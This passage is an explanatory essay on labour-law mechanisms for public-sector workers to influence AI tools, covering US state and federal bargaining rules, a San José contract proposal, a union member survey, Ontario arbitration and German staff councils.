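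Unions may want different arrangements at different stages. The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE, 2026) wants employers to give notice and consult before they introduce AI, and to negotiate over its impact if it will affect jobs or working conditions.

A union can influence the decision indirectly by bargaining over its effects. If a lower threshold means more investigations, the union can demand more caseworkers, and the cost may make the county reconsider. But the union has no right to bargain over the threshold itself, even if its members object that it is wrong for truancy cases.

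### What American law leaves to management

Pennsylvania's public-sector labour law, which covers Allegheny County, does not require employers to bargain over the "utilization of technology". If a union asks, the employer must "meet and discuss" policies that affect working conditions, but the employer makes the final decision. Call screeners who use the AFST therefore probably could not have forced the county to bargain over the tool's two-year prediction target.

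Pennsylvania's state government has also set up a labour-management group on generative AI. Such a group can hear about a problem long before the next contract negotiation, but its role is consultative unless management needs its agreement. Pennsylvania's group covers the state's own workforce, so it does little for a county's call screeners.

Washington State law bars state agencies from bargaining with their employees' unions over the use of technology. A bill there would require state and local governments to bargain over adopting AI. Legislators were considering the bill in July 2026, according to the Mackinac Center's *Should government unions have the power to block AI?* (2026). But the legislature's regular session had ended in March, and a bill that had not passed by then would have to start again in 2027.

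Under a 1978 law, a federal agency could choose whether to bargain over the technology its staff use, but had to negotiate over procedures and arrangements for employees a change would harm. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that removed collective bargaining rights at many agencies, citing national security. The Department of Veterans Affairs ended most of its union contracts that August. Clinicians there who use the department's chatbots could no longer count on a union to negotiate over training or the planned penalties for inappropriate use.

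Unions challenged the order in court. Some judges blocked it in 2025, but appeals courts let it take effect while the cases continued. The House of Representatives voted that December to restore the lost rights, but the measure also needed the Senate's approval. Federal staff may still comment on high-impact AI under the White House's rules, but an agency that ignores their comments does not have to negotiate.

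### Terms that could go into a contract

The Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley, keeps an inventory of technology clauses in American union contracts. In *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) notes that unions of public employees, nurses and professional athletes have negotiated for notice of automated management and surveillance tools and for limits on them. The inventory shows what unions have won, but not how many workers have similar protection or whether employers comply.

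Automated management and surveillance tools monitor employees, assign their shifts or help to decide their pay. A contract that limits these tools may do nothing about an inaccurate risk score that staff use to assess a family. To influence that score, staff need clauses that cover the tools they use to do their work.

IFPTE Local 21 drafted such clauses in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Change* (2026), a bargaining proposal it put to the City of San José, California, on 19 March. The proposal covers engineers, maintenance supervisors and managers. Its opening clause names a different union as the city's partner, so the text may have come from another set of negotiations. It still shows in detail what a public-sector union might ask for.

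The San José clause would require the city to notify the union at least 180 days before seeking bids for an AI system, and to finish negotiating with the union before buying or piloting it. By contrast, a hospital clause in Law Insider's *Common use of ARTICLE TECHNOLOGICAL CHANGE Clause in Contracts* gives the union 30 days' notice of changes "which the Hospital has decided to introduce". The earlier notice would let San José staff question what a system is meant to predict before the city had paid for anything. The union still could not veto a system, because California law generally lets a city act on its own once negotiations deadlock and the required procedures are over.

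A joint committee would review new systems, and union members would attend on paid time. Under a template from ISEA (2026), an Iowa teachers' union, a similar committee would meet at least quarterly during working hours. Paid time matters because the front-line workers who know most about a tool may otherwise be too busy to attend. Both committees would also include community members, who could speak up for people whom a tool misjudges.

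The San José union also wanted information about "known system limitations or error rates". Under its proposal, the city could keep source code secret, and the union could hire its own technical expert, who might have to sign a confidentiality agreement. An expert would make an audit much more useful to staff, few of whom could interpret a table of error rates alone. But the city would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to provide the information, and its agreement with a vendor might forbid disclosure, so an agency would have to secure access when it buys the tool.

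Under the override clause, employees "may override automated recommendations when necessary to perform their duties", and the city could not discipline them "solely for exercising professional judgment". In Allegheny, a clause like this might have reassured supervisors who thought someone was watching their override rate. It would not have stopped the monthly meetings, because discussing the rate does not count as discipline.

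The most ambitious clause would require the city to discuss with the union any concerns staff raised about a system's reliability, accuracy or fairness. Possible remedies include "suspension or discontinuation of the system where appropriate". This would give staff more influence over how a system is improved than they have in any of the American agencies described so far. But the city would have to negotiate over remedies only if it and the union had both identified a significant problem, so a manager could still reply that the tool is working as intended. The union could then file a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has broken the contract.

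Grievances over AI can succeed. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) describes how unionised journalists at Politico forced management into arbitration over AI in the newsroom. The arbitrator ruled in late 2025 that the company had broken the AI terms of its contract. Politico is a private company, though, and an arbitrator may find it easier to tell whether an employer gave notice than whether a risk score is accurate. A public-sector union could make its AI clause easier to enforce by asking for commitments an arbitrator can check, such as a written answer to every error report within ten days.

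### What union members report

Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist at Columbia University, surveyed 1,634 American union members in January and February 2025 with the polling company YouGov. He asked about the terms in their contracts on electronic monitoring and automated tools for tracking workers, so the results apply only indirectly to tools that score or decide cases.

| Members' answers | Share |
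|---|---|
| Contract has at least one such provision | 38% |
| Employer must give notice of new tools | 23% |
| Employer must explain how it will use the data | 18% |
| Workers may correct the data | 12% |
| Do not know whether the contract has any such provision | 42% |

The last figure is the most worrying for unions, because workers are unlikely to use a right they have never heard of. Coverage was about the same in the public and private sectors but varied widely between unions. In AFSCME, a large union of public employees, 17% of members reported at least one provision, compared with 55% in the Service Employees International Union, which represents both public and private workers.

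In the survey, 38% of members said they had meaningful input into how their workplace used technology, and 34% said they did not. Members with a provision scored about one point higher than other members on the question's five-point scale. The difference was 0.75 points after Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for their union, sector and personal characteristics. The survey took place only once, so it cannot show that anything changed after a union won a provision.

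Hertel-Fernandez does not claim that the provisions caused the difference. Employers who already listen to staff may be more willing to agree to such provisions, and members who take an interest in technology are more likely to know what their contract says about it. About half of the members whose contracts dated from 2021 or earlier reported a provision, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. This is puzzling, because newer contracts should have had more provisions if unions had been responding to the recent spread of AI.

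Members felt more influential when their contracts gave them notice, an explanation, access to the data or a right to correct it. A right to dispute decisions made with the data was not linked to feeling more influential. Workers might feel more influential when they learn about a tool early than when they can only challenge it afterwards, but the survey cannot rule out other explanations. Unions that had prepared to strike were about seven percentage points more likely to have a provision, as were unions that had invited members to bargaining sessions.

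### Ontario's hospitals and Michigan's task force

Ontario's hospital workers cannot legally strike, so an arbitration board settles their contract terms when negotiations fail. In 2026 a three-member board set the contract for about 14,000 allied and paramedical employees at 57 hospitals. Their union, the Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU), wanted hospitals to give notice whenever they anticipated using AI. The board rejected the proposal on 17 August, finding that the contract's existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).

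Although OPSEU did not win its proposed clause, it can cite the board's view that the existing article applies if a hospital introduces an AI system without notice. How much this helps depends on when the article requires notice. The hospital clause in Law Insider, for example, applies only to changes that will "significantly change the status of employees". Under such wording, a hospital would not have to give notice of a tool that ranked patients badly but did not threaten anyone's job. OPSEU's proposal would have covered that tool, but it could also have required notice of trivial uses, such as a new grammar checker. A clause limited to tools that affect patients' care or employees' work might have been easier to defend.

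Other Canadian employers have declined to negotiate at all. Crystal Braunwarth, co-chair of the British Columbia Federation of Labour's AI committee, says employers argue that nobody yet knows what AI is and that it is "moving too fast" (Phan Nay, 2026, *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*). Rapid change is a good reason to avoid detailed rules about particular products, but employers can still promise notice or a reply to error reports. Kaiser Permanente, a large private health organisation in the United States, has agreed to bring workers' views into its decisions about AI (MIT Sloan, 2026, *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*).

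Canada's federal unions are asking for standing committees, which do not have to wait for the next round of bargaining. The Public Service Alliance of Canada (PSAC) wants one to manage AI's risks to safety, psychological health and privacy. PIPSC, a union of federal professionals, wants a permanent committee to oversee AI across the public sector. Such oversight could fill a gap in the federal directive on automated decisions, which does not require institutions to consult the staff who use a system.

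In Michigan, the dispute is over whether work done by AI counts as subcontracting. The state's Civil Service Commission, which sets rules for about 50,000 state employees, formed a task force on 13 May 2026 to review how agencies contract work out. Each union appoints one member, and the office that negotiates with the unions picks five. The resolution creating the task force does not mention AI, but Joseph Bellgowan, a labour relations specialist with a state employees' union, argued that when AI does work a civil servant would otherwise do, "that is subcontracting".

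If the commission accepted this, the rules on outsourcing would apply to AI, and agencies might have to justify a system before using it. The argument is fairly strong when an outside company's software takes over a clerk's work processing forms. It is much weaker for a decision-support tool like the AFST, because call screeners still do their jobs and nobody used to calculate a child's chance of removal from hundreds of data fields. The rules might therefore apply to a harmless program that replaces a few hours of typing but not to a faulty risk score that replaces no one's work.

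### German staff councils

German public employees have a form of co-decision that American unions lack. Staff in a federal authority elect a staff council (*Personalrat*), which is separate from any union. Under the Federal Staff Representation Act, the authority needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The German states have their own laws for state and local staff.

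The courts interpret "designed to monitor" broadly. Software normally counts if it can monitor staff, even if managers do not plan to use it that way. A benefits system that records which officer overrode which result would probably need the council's agreement. If the council refuses, the dispute goes to higher levels of the administration and, if still unresolved, to a conciliation board with members from both sides and a neutral chair.

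A council can use this power to negotiate a written agreement about the software. The agreement could, for example, let managers see override totals for each type of case but not for each officer. That would have addressed one of the Allegheny supervisors' main fears while leaving analysts enough data to find a bad default.

The power depends on whether a tool can monitor employees, not on whether it treats the public correctly, although a council can use its leverage to raise other concerns. Councils also have a say when an authority introduces fundamentally new working methods, but on some matters the conciliation board can only make a recommendation.

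These limits have a constitutional basis. In 1995 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that when a decision significantly affects how an authority carries out its duties to citizens, the final say must remain with officials answerable to parliament. Staff can have a strong say over whether software monitors them, but a staff council cannot have the final say over who receives a benefit, because voters have not chosen it to make that decision.

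### The public's interest in new tools

Michael Reitz makes a similar objection to union power in an article for the Mackinac Center, a free-market research institute in Michigan. He argues that if technology can provide better services at lower cost, "union demands should not stand in the way". He compares such technology to the shipping container, which American dockworkers resisted because it threatened their jobs, but which cut unloading times from weeks to hours and made transport far cheaper.

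The objection has force in public services because delay can hurt people who have no part in the bargaining. If a union had held up Larimer County's risk score for a year to protect jobs, some children would probably have suffered injuries that the score could have helped prevent. A benefits applicant who waits months for a decision also has an interest in faster software. Union officials answer to their members, and most of those applicants are not members.

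The comparison with containers works less well for accuracy. A shipping customer can see that cargo is damaged and switch companies, but a family with an unfairly high risk score usually cannot detect the error or turn to another agency. If managers are also under pressure to deliver savings, as they were during Robodebt, staff may be the only people who both see the error and have a reason to object.

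In 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' union agreed to let employers introduce new machinery in return for employer-funded income guarantees and better retirement terms. Mechanisation went ahead, but workers received a share of the gains and had less to lose by cooperating.

The Economic Policy Institute, which has close ties to unions, argues for more bargaining in *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (30 November 2026). It says that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs and that unions give them the power to win protections. It cites limits on surveillance and safeguards against job losses that unions have already secured.

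The first part of that argument is persuasive for faults that show up in daily work, such as missing records or a score that rises because a father is absent, but less so for faults that appear only in large samples, including some kinds of racial bias. The institute's main legislative example, the PRO Act, would do little for public employees directly because it would amend the law on private-sector bargaining, which does not cover federal, state or local government agencies.

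Many public employees have no union, even where the law lets them bargain. Nearly 90% of American workers lack union representation, according to Axios. Membership is much higher in government, at about a third of employees, but the majority would still have to rely on legal duties or a voluntary feedback channel instead.

### Can unions bargain over jobs and errors separately?

Job protection and the review of faulty systems are easy to separate on paper. San José's union put layoffs and system review in different sections of its proposal, and the city could have accepted the review section without the one on layoffs. The job clauses are also much more open to Reitz's objection. One would stop the city from using AI for new functions that might replace future union positions, however well the system worked. The review clauses would only require the city to discuss evidence that a system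 was unreliable or unfair.

In negotiations, however, a union may trade one demand for another. AI was one of about 20 non-wage issues that OPSEU took to arbitration, and a union in that position could reasonably give up a clause about error rates to get better job security. Its members would feel a layoff immediately, whereas a more accurate tool might mainly benefit other people. Unions also care about the public. DC 37's *Making AI Work for Labor* (2026) includes testimony from the head of this New York City union that agencies are "aggressively introducing AI" in work affecting people's health and welfare. The testimony also warned that AI was reducing workers' skills, and a manager could easily dismiss the concern about the public as a cover for the concern about jobs.

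Settling job security first could make workers' error reports more credible. Workers who expect a tool to replace them have a reason to exaggerate its faults, and managers have a reason to suspect them of it. If the agency guarantees for three years that nobody will lose their job because of the tool, both reasons become weaker. The agency gives up some of the savings, but it may get better information about whether the tool works.

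The agency and the union could then hand the feedback channel to a standing committee that includes people who use the service and has no role in negotiations over pay or jobs. The committee could recommend fixes to the tool, but elected leaders would still decide what the tool is for, which would respect the principle behind the German ruling.

Staffing is hard to separate from accuracy because people need time to catch mistakes. Suppose a council introduces a transcription tool that halves the time social workers spend on notes, then gives each of them twice as many families. Nobody loses a job, but the social workers no longer have time to check the notes properly. A contract could set a minimum time for checking each note or limit each worker's caseload. The council might see such a clause as a way to protect jobs, which it partly would be, but it would also help keep false statements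 out of families' files.
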